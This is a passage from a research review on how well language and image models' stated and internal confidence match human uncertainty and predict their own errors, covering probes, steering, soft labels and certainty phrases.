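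The study also didn't ask participants how confident they were. It generally calculates confidence as one minus uncertainty. If 70 percent of people choose the correct answer and the others split evenly among three wrong ones, the normalised entropy of their answers is 0.68 and confidence is 0.32. The group then looks underconfident by 38 points, although its members may have judged their own chances perfectly. If a shared misconception leads everyone to the same wrong answer, the group's confidence is 1 and its accuracy is 0. The study also used 17 measures for the models, so each model had many chances to do well on at least one.

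A fair comparison would ask people and models for the same kind of confidence and score both in the same way. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this, and the best models scored about the same as their human tester, but the study had only one tester.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that current models, like people, are overconfident on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they fixed its plan in advance.

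An earlier study, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), found a weaker resemblance. The confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B responded less to difficulty than people's does. When the models were asked to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age, their confidence changed in line with stereotypes, but their accuracy stayed the same. So a model can pick up human biases that make its stated confidence less reliable.

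### Why copying human doubt isn't enough

Human doubt shows which questions people find hard. It helps predict a model's errors only if those questions are also hard for the model.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and people are sure of 50 of them and unsure of the other 50. The model copies them exactly, stating 90 percent confidence on the first group and 60 percent on the second, so its uncertainty alignment is perfect. But if it has learned from different material than people have, it might get 75 percent right in each group. Its calibration error would then be 0.15, and its AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance. If its accuracy were instead 90 percent on the first group and 60 percent on the second, the same stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

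One of the ten models in the 2025 survey study was an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B. On the opinion questions, several of its entropy measures correlated with human disagreement at 0.5 or more, as they did for the other models. But on the factual questions in MMLU, most of the same measures were slightly higher when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong, the opposite of what a useful measure of uncertainty should show.

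A model can also be right to be more certain than people are. For *VisAlign*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) collected judgements from 134 people on each of a set of blurred, cropped or otherwise degraded photographs. Participants could name one of ten mammals or decline to answer, so their answers showed in detail how unsure people were about each photograph. The researchers then scored image models by how far their probabilities were from the human ones. A model scores badly if it confidently and correctly recognises a zebra in an image too blurred for most people to identify. Lee and colleagues seem to have recognised this problem, because their separate reliability score treats such an answer as neither good nor bad.

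The nurse needs to know how much the model's mistakes overlap with people's. The overlap may be large where a model learned a subject mainly from human writing that contains the same gaps and misconceptions. But then the model may share people's unjustified certainty as well as their doubts.

### Image models and soft labels

Ordinary image classifiers show little uncertainty alignment. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, compared the entropy of human labels with the uncertainty of two standard networks on three sets of images. They tried six methods of training a network or estimating its uncertainty, some of them designed to improve calibration. They then retrained the networks with soft labels based on the share of people who chose each category. These are the correlations with human uncertainty:

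| Image set | Human labels per image | Ordinary training | Best of the six methods | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-N | about 4 to 6 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet-16H | about 4 to 6 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The correlations on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H were weak but statistically significant, so Mendes and colleagues go too far in describing the first results as showing no correlation. A handful of labels gives only a rough estimate of how unsure people are about an image, which limits how high any correlation could be. That can't fully explain the CIFAR-N results, though, because ImageNet-16H had about as few labels per image and the highest correlations.

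They also split the images by whether people and the network classified them correctly. On images that people got right and the network got wrong, where a user would most want a warning, none of the six methods gave a correlation above 0.10 between human uncertainty and the network's. However, people agree about most of these images, so there is little human uncertainty to correlate with. The networks may have been unsure about many of them without the correlation showing it.

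Soft labels raised all three correlations, although the one for CIFAR-N remained insignificant. These results show that the networks' uncertainty became more like people's, but not that it became a better guide to the networks' errors. The paper reports no other results for soft labels, although its abstract says that they can improve calibration without reducing accuracy.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) point out in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* that collecting many labels for an image often corrects a wrong label, so earlier gains from soft labels might have come from better data. To separate the effect of soft labels from that of corrected labels, they recruited 480 people to relabel images of handwritten and artificially generated digits. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9 rather than giving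 percentages, because people are poor at estimating their own certainty numerically.

They then trained the same small networks on three kinds of labels:

- **Original labels.** For the artificial digits, another model had produced these.
- **New majority labels.** Each image has one label, the digit that most participants saw.
- **Human soft labels.** Each image has the full spread of participants' answers.

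Comparing the original labels with the new majority labels shows the effect of correcting labels, and comparing the majority labels with the soft labels shows the effect of including human doubt. On artificial digits that everyone agreed about, one network gained 14.8 percentage points in accuracy from the majority labels and another 4.0 from the soft labels. Much of the apparent benefit of human doubt can therefore come from corrected labels.

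The soft labels had a clearer effect on uncertainty. On the artificial digits, the correlation between one network's confidence and the share of participants who were unsure went from −0.38 with majority labels to −0.72 with soft labels. A negative correlation is the human-like direction, since confidence should fall as doubt rises. With the original labels, which came from another model, the correlation was only −0.10. A developer who wants human-like doubt therefore can't assume that a model's probabilities can replace human labels.

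Pavlovic and colleagues say that soft labels improve calibration, but they mainly measure it by how close a network's probabilities are to the spread of human answers, using the same formula that AligNet uses as its training loss. They prefer this measure to ECE because ECE uses only the most probable answer, which makes it a poor fit for images that people really do see differently. Their choice is reasonable if the aim is to predict what people will see, which is different from being right about what the image shows.

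In one of their examples, someone asked to write a 7 may produce a figure that most other people read as a 1. If 80 percent of people see a 1, a network that gives "1" a probability of 80 percent is perfectly calibrated in this sense. But it assigns 80 percent probability to the wrong digit for anyone who needs to know what the writer meant, such as a pharmacist reading a handwritten dose.

### Images built to divide models

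Most randomly chosen photographs are easy to classify, so they may not reveal differences between people and models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) therefore used images designed to make models disagree. The researchers used four classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks. For each image, they picked two of the classifiers and a different target label for each, such as "lion" and "race car". They then searched for an input to an image generator that would produce a picture the first classifier confidently called a lion and the second a race car.

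This produced 1,008 images, three for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered category pairs. Sixty people took part, with ten judging each image. They chose between the two categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

The four classifiers agreed with individual participants on 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the images designed around them, where chance is 50 percent. The majority view of the other participants matched the same choices 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time, so the images weren't simply too ambiguous to judge. Even when a participant was certain, the classifiers agreed 48.0 to 52.6 percent of the time, while other people's majority view matched about 93 percent of the time.

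On the most divisive images, each classifier gave the category it chose an average probability of 99 percent, counting only the two categories on offer. When the researchers used a score that also took account of how confident people and models were, they found a weak match for two of the classifiers (0.10 and 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relation) and no significant match for the other two.

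This result follows partly from the design. The two classifiers always disagree about an image, and a participant has to choose one of the two categories, so every choice agrees with exactly one classifier. The average agreement across the four classifiers therefore had to be about 50 percent, but the design didn't determine how that agreement would be distributed among them. If one classifier had classified the images as people do, it would have scored far above the others. When the researchers simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier reached 85.5 to 87.9 percent agreement. In the real data, none of the four scored far above the others.

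A less biased comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time, so the classifiers weren't just like unusual people. The classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2 percent of the time, so they didn't share a common non-human way of classifying the images either.

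Images chosen this way can prove that a mismatch exists and reveal differences that ordinary test images would miss. They can't show how often the mismatch occurs in normal use, because the researchers searched for cases where it does. The 99 percent probabilities therefore don't show that these classifiers are overconfident by about 50 points on everyday photographs. The images also covered only eight categories. People may have similar blind spots that nobody has found, since researchers can't search for images that fool a particular person the way they can with a network.

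The study also does not test whether representational alignment helps. The researchers selected their models for adversarial robustness, but a classifier can have either property without the other. They compared category choices rather than similarity matrices, so a model with a high alignment score might have done better.

Running the same experiment on a classifier before and after AligNet could answer this. Designing new images around the retrained version would be important, because agreement with people can change with the images even when the classifier stays the same. When the four original classifiers judged images designed to divide other models, their agreement with people was between 64.6 and 72.0 percent.

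## From internal signal to stated certainty in language models

When a chatbot tells the nurse that two drugs are safe together and adds "90 percent", its internal activity first comes to favour that answer over another, and it produces the number later. The four-step argument needs a human-like signal early in this process and a faithful report of that signal at the end. Researchers can look for both in models whose internal activity they can record and change. Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind is the first author of four of the studies that do this.

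### How confidence should behave

Neuroscientists have long studied confidence in animals, which can't report it. In one type of experiment, a rat smells a mixture of two odours, goes left or right depending on which is stronger, and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. Researchers treat its willingness to wait as a measure of its confidence.

A standard account of such behaviour is statistical decision confidence, which defines confidence as the probability that a choice is correct given the evidence inside the decision maker. Let Δ be the strength of the evidence that the experimenter provides, positive if it favours one option and negative if it favours the other. The decision maker has only a noisy version of it:

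d = Δ + ε

where ε is the noise. The sign of d determines the choice, and the further d is from zero, the more likely the choice is to be correct.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested whether the difference between the logits of a model's two possible answers behaves like d. In the earlier example, "safe" had a logit of 3 and "unsafe" a logit of 1, so the difference is 2. A model computes the same logits every time it gets the same input, so repeating a question adds no noise. The researchers therefore varied irrelevant details of each image, such as the exact position of a circle, while keeping the strength of the evidence fixed.

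If the logit difference works like d, it should have four signatures:

1. The more the evidence favours an answer, the more often the model chooses it.
2. The logit difference rises and falls with the evidence.
3. Among equally hard questions, answers with a larger logit difference are more often right.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, the size of the logit difference grows on right answers and shrinks on wrong ones.

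Many signals that merely follow the evidence would have the first two signatures, so the other two matter more.

The fourth may seem odd, since one might expect strong evidence to raise confidence whether or not the answer turns out right. To see why it doesn't, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and Δ favours the right answer:

| Strength of evidence (Δ) | Share of answers wrong | Average size of d when right | Average size of d when wrong |
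|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

Ordinary noise can cause an error when the evidence is weak, and it sometimes pushes d well onto the wrong side of zero. Only extreme noise can cause an error when the evidence is strong, and noise extreme enough to push d far past zero is rarer still, so in most of these errors d is just past zero and confidence is low. On a graph of confidence against evidence strength, the lines for right and wrong answers therefore start together and spread apart, a shape known as a folded X. A signal that depended only on how easy a question looks would rise for both right and wrong answers.

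### Where models show the pattern

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that handles images as well as text, had all four signatures on three simple visual tasks: picking the patch with the higher contrast, picking the larger of two circles, and judging whether a shape was angular or round. On the contrast task, the size of the logit difference rose by 8.08 per unit of evidence on right answers and fell by 1.11 on wrong ones.

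Two of Google's Gemma models showed much the same pattern, and so did Gemini Flash 3, which reasons before it answers. The one exception was Gemma 3 12B on the contrast task, where confidence on wrong answers stayed flat. (The researchers left out Gemma 4 12B on circle size because it was close to guessing.)

The pattern also appeared in a test of memory. Given the names of two cities, Qwen picked the one with the larger population only 61.8 percent of the time. Even so, as the population gap widened, its logit difference grew when it was right and shrank when it was wrong.

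Complex visual reasoning gave a different result. Qwen and Gemini answered questions about computer-generated scenes blurred to different degrees, such as whether a scene contained equal numbers of two kinds of object. The logit difference still helped predict which answers were right, even at a fixed level of blur. But as the images got clearer, the logit difference on wrong answers stayed roughly flat in three of the four combinations of model and task and rose slightly in the fourth, rather than falling.

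Kumaran and colleagues consider this result unresolved rather than a failure, because blur removes information without favouring either answer. It therefore isn't a measure of Δ, and the theory makes no firm prediction about it. That seems right, but it means the test can't yet be applied to most questions people care about. For example, nobody has a scale for how strongly the evidence favours "safe" for a given pair of drugs.

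Even where all four signatures hold, they don't show whether a model is calibrated, since tripling every logit difference would leave them intact. To get calibrated probabilities from Qwen, the researchers had to fit a temperature to its record of right and wrong answers.

A follow-up on the contrast task shows that a model can rank its answers well by how likely they are to be correct and still be badly calibrated. The researchers showed Qwen its own answers and told it to withhold any that it thought had less than a 60 percent chance of being correct. It withheld 87.7 percent of them. The answers it released were right 99.95 percent of the time, and the logit difference predicted well which ones it would release. But the answers it withheld were right 91.2 percent of the time, far above the 60 percent in the instruction, and they included about 87 percent of all its right answers. The researchers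 had chosen the 60 percent wording because it led the model to release some answers and withhold others, so the model evidently didn't apply the number literally.

### Confidence stored just after the answer

Users rarely see logits, so the next question is how a model arrives at the confidence it states. It might work this out only when asked, or it might form an assessment while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* The model received a trivia question, the answer it had given and a request to rate its confidence by choosing a phrase such as "almost certain". Its ratings were reasonably good, with a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

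A language model processes text in order, so its activity at each token can depend only on what came before. In these prompts a line break followed the answer, and the request for a rating came after that. If activity at the line break already influences the rating, the model must have formed some assessment before anyone asked for one. The researchers compared this position with the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, and changed the activity at both in several ways:

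- Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activity. The researchers took the difference between average activity on high-confidence and low-confidence answers and added it at the line break. This raised the stated confidence, and the reverse pattern lowered it. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25, compared with layers 30 to 35 at the colon.
- In patching, they first replaced the activity for the answer with an average from other questions, which sent confidence to its lowest level. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone recovered part of the confidence, and restoring it at the colon recovered nearly all.
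- In swapping, they moved activity at the line break from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were the same as before. Moving it in the other direction raised the rating.
- Attention is the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and researchers can block it between chosen positions. Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than blocking its access to an unimportant token. With a short prompt, blocking its access to the line break changed about 21 percent.

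Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model forms its confidence as it finishes the answer, stores it at the next token and retrieves it when it has to give a rating. The same position also mattered in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. But most ratings did not change even under the most disruptive block, and with the original long prompt, blocking access to the line break had no more effect than the control, presumably because the information could travel through other tokens. They therefore describe storage and retrieval as the main route to stated confidence, but not the only one.

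The researchers also asked what the stored information represents. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38 percent. Changing the activity just before the answer, where the model selects its first token, did not affect the rating. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question, instead of just repeating how probable the words were.

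This resembles what psychologists call a second-order account of confidence, in which people assess a choice partly separately from making it. That would be human-like, but it didn't make the ratings better at identifying errors. The average token probability of the answer did so slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

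*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) argues that models contain good information about their accuracy but fail to use it when they state their confidence. Miao and Ungar studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe used a model's activity when it was asked only for an answer to predict how often it would answer the question correctly in 50 attempts. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when it was asked only for a rating.

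Both probes worked. In Qwen, the first one's readings correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of the model's activity. The cosine between the two directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so they were almost at right angles. Miao and Ungar take this as evidence that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it will state.

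A cosine near zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular weights can also make similar predictions. Suppose the activity of two units correlates at 0.9, and one probe uses only the first unit while the other uses only the second. The probes' weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0, but their predictions correlate at 0.9.

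Miao and Ungar also compared larger sets of directions and found them about as far apart as random sets. The two signals are therefore distinct, but the cosine alone doesn't show that stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

The angle also depends on the prompt. In another comparison, Miao and Ungar defined the confidence direction as average activity on high-confidence answers minus average activity on low-confidence ones, and defined the accuracy direction in the same way. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for a rating and a solution together. The negative value means that activity associated with high confidence was associated with low accuracy.

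They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging the chance of success. But their combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activity before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the reversal. The instruction to do both tasks may have. The result matters for the nurse either way, because someone who wants an answer and a certainty rating will usually ask for both at once.

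The most practical result is a repair. For each maths problem, Miao and Ungar used the first probe to estimate the model's chance of success, then steered the model's activity so that its stated confidence moved towards that estimate. The model solved the problems in a separate run, so the steering couldn't affect its answers. These are the calibration errors before and after:

| Model | Stated confidence | After steering |
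|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

This shows that all three models contained much better calibrated information. The steering matters less in practice, since a developer could show users the probe's estimate instead.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the source of the excess confidence. The researchers took wrong answers that two small models had given high confidence ratings, replaced each with the correct answer, and kept the cases in which this made the model less confident. They then traced which components accounted for the difference. Removing fewer than 0.6 percent of the connections between components eliminated about three-quarters of the model's internal preference for high ratings over low ones.

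Largely the same components were responsible for high ratings on trivia and multiple-choice questions, and they responded to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it was correct. This suggests that part of a high rating can be a habit rather than an assessment of the answer.

Weakening these components reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.2 3B on one set of trivia questions from 0.570 to 0.020. A milder intervention left a calibration error of 0.063 but had a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). The last of the improvement in calibration therefore probably came with a loss of discrimination, as with the model that states 65 percent for every answer.

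### Commitment and correctness

Confidence signals also affect what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an extra option to decline. Steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence made it more willing to answer but no more accurate. The share of questions it declined fell from 66.5 to 7.0 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent.

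Stated confidence helped predict which questions the models would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. But it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. A later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), investigated what else stated confidence might be measuring.

In Kumaran's study, eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each saw its own answer again and decided whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The original rating predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. For token probabilities, the two AUROCs did not differ reliably.

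A gap like this is not enough to show that stated confidence is faulty. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, stating 70 percent confidence on half of them and 60 percent on the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. It commits to every answer at 70 percent and withholds every answer at 60 percent. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But the AUROC for correctness is only 0.55, because 30 percent of the answers it commits to are wrong and 60 percent of those it withholds are right. The gap is 0.45 even though the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

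Kumaran recognised this problem and ran a further test on the four models that answered without reasoning first. He removed the part of their stated confidence that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right (0.49). If stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted neither.

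He interprets the remainder as readiness to commit, but it could also be a mistaken estimate of correctness. If a model treats a familiar name as a sign that an answer is right when familiarity is no guide, familiar names will raise its stated confidence and its willingness to commit but not its accuracy. The experiment can't easily distinguish these explanations. The consequence for the nurse is much the same either way, because in these models the part of stated confidence that went beyond token probability didn't help to identify errors.

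Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's internal activity just after it answered, before it was told to decide whether to commit to the answer. One probe predicted that later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.01). Steering the model along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was independent of token probability changed how often it withheld its answers.

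The activity that earlier experiments had linked to stated confidence contains much more information about what the model will do with its answer than about whether the answer is right. In Kumaran's results, stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones, but less well than its strong link to the model's decisions might suggest.

### Probes compared with stated confidence

If a model's report loses information, a probe should be able to recover some of it. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this on EF-8B, a model trained to forecast news events, and on two general-purpose GLM models. Their probes used activity recorded while the models reasoned about a question and estimated whether the final forecast would turn out right:

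| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

For EF-8B, the probe halved the calibration error but was no better at distinguishing right forecasts from wrong ones. The model's ranking of its forecasts was fine, but its probabilities were too high. Forecasts it gave a 93 percent chance came true about 70 percent of the time, and those it gave a 75 percent chance came true only 44 percent of the time. A developer could fix much of this without a probe by replacing 93 with 70 and 75 with 44.

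The GLM results are stronger evidence of lost information, because no adjustment that preserves a ranking can raise the AUROC. Some of the probe's advantage could still have come from cases where the model had already written its answer or probability in the reasoning the probe used. When the researchers excluded those cases, the AUROC improvement remained clear for GLM-4.5-Air but was no longer statistically reliable for GLM-4.7-Flash.

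Comparisons of calibration error also tend to favour the probe, because it is trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the model's stated confidence is not adjusted. In a separate test on competition maths, Sarfati and colleagues adjusted the stated confidence of a Qwen model that had already been trained to be well calibrated. The adjusted confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe was still better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities.

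A user cannot always make up for a poor number by reading the model's reasoning. The researchers removed news articles from EF-8B's prompts one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than 5 points, and in 107 of them the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. A reader could have understood those 107 explanations without learning that the missing article mattered. Changes in the forecast had a rank correlation of 0.57 with changes in a probe's estimate, but only 0.22 with changes in the reasoning.

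A probe can also detect a model's mistakes without predicting whether its final answer will be wrong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) planted mistakes in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems and gave the problems to small Qwen and Llama models. Probes detected the planted mistakes almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.98, but the same probes did no better than chance at predicting whether a mistake would make the final answer wrong. The models' stated confidence didn't help predict this either, because it took only two extreme values, and the error rates at both were similar.

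Goel and colleagues claim only that the information is present, not that the models use it. They trained the probes to detect mistakes, so a probe trained directly on final failures might have done better. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that an accurate internal signal is the model's real confidence. A company that offered the nurse a number from a probe would have to show that the probe predicts errors in the answers the nurse receives.

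### Where the findings conflict

These studies differ on how much information models' reports leave out. Miao and Ungar describe poor calibration as a failure to report information already present in the model. But in Gemma 4 31B, the correctness probe did only about as well as the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined, and in EF-8B, the probe ranked forecasts no better than the model's own statement. In those two cases, simple probes recovered little extra information about errors.

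The findings also differ on when the information appears. For EF-8B, a probe reached an AUROC of about 0.76 before the model began to reason, and Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe also used activity from before the answer. In Gemma 4, a correctness probe applied at the end of the question was almost at chance, and the signal appeared only after the answer. The tasks may explain the difference, since one can often tell how hard a maths problem or forecasting question will be from reading it, but it is much harder to tell from a trivia question whether one is about to pick the wrong option.

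Token probabilities did well in the studies where the answer was a single letter or word, but very badly in some others. Miao and Ungar found that on maths problems with long written solutions, token probabilities had calibration errors of about 0.7, far worse than stated confidence. In the reasoning models Kumaran studied, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons. These results don't justify treating token probability as the model's true confidence and the stated number as a distorted version of it.

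The two studies of stored confidence are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Both found that activity after the answer contains much information that token probabilities don't. The first study calls this a richer evaluation of the answer. The second finds that, in models that answer directly, the information stated confidence adds to token probability is mostly about commitment. The second interpretation has more support because only the second study tested whether this added information predicts correctness.

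All the experiments on internal activity used open-weight models, many with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Researchers studied GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 3 only through their outputs and token probabilities. The leading commercial chatbots may report their confidence more faithfully. However, they have not become better at identifying their own failures on GAIA, which is consistent with their reports following commitment to an answer more than its correctness.

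### A human-like signal with an unreliable report

The logit results are some of the best evidence for step 2 of the argument. On simple tasks, a quantity inside several models behaves like confidence in theories of human and animal decisions, including the fall on errors that a cruder signal would not show. But the similarity is in how the signal responds to evidence. A model and a person could both show a folded X even if their confidence is low on different images, and any system that makes choices from noisy evidence in this way would show one too. None of these studies measured whether models with more human-like representations show more of these signatures of confidence.

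Step 3 is harder to defend, because the number a user sees comes from a later stage that other influences can change, as the swapping experiment showed. Making the report more human-like might not help, because second-order accounts hold that people also construct their reported confidence after choosing, partly from cues that can mislead them, such as how easily the answer came to mind.

The fixes that worked were Miao and Ungar's steering, the probes for the forecasting models and the adjusted confidence in the maths test. All three depended on records of which answers had been right, and none used human judgements of similarity.

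## What certainty words mean to models and to their readers

Chatbots often express their certainty in words. Suppose the nurse's chatbot says it is "very likely" that the two drugs are safe together, instead of giving a percentage. If the model uses the phrase for 70 percent certainty and the nurse reads it as 85 percent, even a faithful report will mislead the nurse. If both use it for 85 percent, the nurse still needs to know how often the model's "very likely" answers are right.

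### Turning phrases into numbers

Psychologists have long measured the meaning of phrases like "unlikely" by asking people to translate them into probabilities, and researchers now give language models the same task. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences like "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". Participants estimated how probable the speaker thought the event was, from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The researchers combined 14 phrases with 60 statements that nobody could check, such as how many pets someone's boss has, so that participants' own knowledge couldn't affect their answers. Ten models did the same task.

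A model's score for each answer was the percentage of human answers that gave the same number. If 25 percent of people translate "likely" as 70, a model that answers 70 scores 25. Always giving the most common number would score 27.6 on average. Individual people averaged 17.6, and seven of the ten models clearly beat them, including GPT-4 at 24.4 and Gemini at 25.4. Two small models scored 8.1 and 11.1. The better models stay closer to the most common reading than individual people, whose readings vary, but they don't necessarily understand the phrases better.

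Belem and colleagues then used true and false trivia statements. A speaker who calls a statement "likely" expresses the same certainty whether or not the statement is true, so the number given for that certainty shouldn't change. Yet the six best models gave numbers 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false, a much larger difference than people showed. For "possible", the reported difference was 49.5 points. On another 400 statements, about science, nine of the ten models again gave lower numbers when the statement was false, by 6 to 17 points.

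The same thing can happen when a model summarises a text. ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. The weaker headline no longer reports how sure the scientists in the passage were, though it may do less harm because the vaccine claim is false. A nurse who asked a model to summarise a colleague's notes could get a summary that mixes the model's uncertainty with the colleague's.

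### Understanding the words and using them

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to translate 11 certainty phrases into numbers, without giving a speaker or a statement. Each model translated each phrase ten times, and the researchers compared the results with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

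The models put the phrases in the same order as people and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated the other phrases somewhat higher than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models rated at about 51 and people at 37. But people disagree widely about "possible", and other collections of human data put its average at 42 or 46, so part of the difference depends on which human data the models are compared with.

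Petridis and colleagues warn that this upward shift could give false reassurance. If a model estimates a 25 percent chance of a side effect and calls it "unlikely", a reader who takes that to mean 18 percent will think the risk is lower than the model estimated. This assumes that models choose words by the same scale they use to interpret them. The researchers partly tested that assumption by giving a model a number, asking for a phrase that described it, and then asking in a separate query what number the phrase meant.

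GPT-5.5's final number was within 4.5 points of the original on average, Claude Opus 4.5's within 6.6 and GPT-4o's within 7.1. A model that always output 50 would be off by about 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse. Asking for an explanation usually made a model's translations more consistent, but it also caused some strange errors. In one trial, gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 percent because it was estimating how often the prompt's text would appear in ordinary writing.

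In the round trip, the researchers supply the probability. When a model answers a real question, it also has to judge how likely its answer is to be right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, came closer to testing this. They gave models a list of uncertainty phrases and told them to work some into their answers to exam questions. They then recorded which phrases each answer contained and whether it was correct, and fitted a score to every phrase. The confidence of an answer with n phrases is the average of their scores:

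confidence = (1/n) Σ c_i

The fitting procedure chose the scores c_i so that this confidence predicted correctness as well as possible. Here are some of the scores for GPT-4o on a set of science questions, beside average human readings that the researchers compiled from earlier studies:

| Phrase | Human reading | Score fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
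| confident | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

Both tests included GPT-4o. It translated phrases quite consistently for Petridis and colleagues, but its "very likely" scored far below its "I think" in these scores. These results are compatible because a model can interpret a phrase in the conventional way and still attach it to answers that are less reliable than the phrase implies.

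However, a phrase's score isn't the share of answers containing it that were right. Suppose "likely" appears only in answers that also contain "absolutely certain", and half of those answers are correct. If "absolutely certain" scores 1, the best-fitting score for "likely" is 0, because the two then average one half, even though half the answers containing "likely" were right. The researchers may also have stretched the scores to fill the scale, since the lowest score in the table is exactly 0 and the highest is exactly 1.

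The fitting also pulled the scores of similar phrases closer together, and it seems to have measured similarity by spelling. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct three-letter sequences, so they would count as similar even though they are near opposites in meaning. The prompt also told GPT-4o to include uncertainty phrases, and it may have added some only to follow that instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how the model uses these words when nobody asks for them.

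AUROC gives a more convincing comparison because it depends only on ranking. When Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's certainty phrases by the meanings people give them, the AUROC on a set of school maths problems was 0.41, which is worse than chance. With fitted scores it was about 0.6. But the human meanings beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, so they usually carried some information about which answers were right.

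### A shared meaning can still mislead

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and calls every answer "very likely" to be right. Readers take the phrase to mean about 85 percent, as in the table above, so they expect around 15 mistakes, but the model makes 40.

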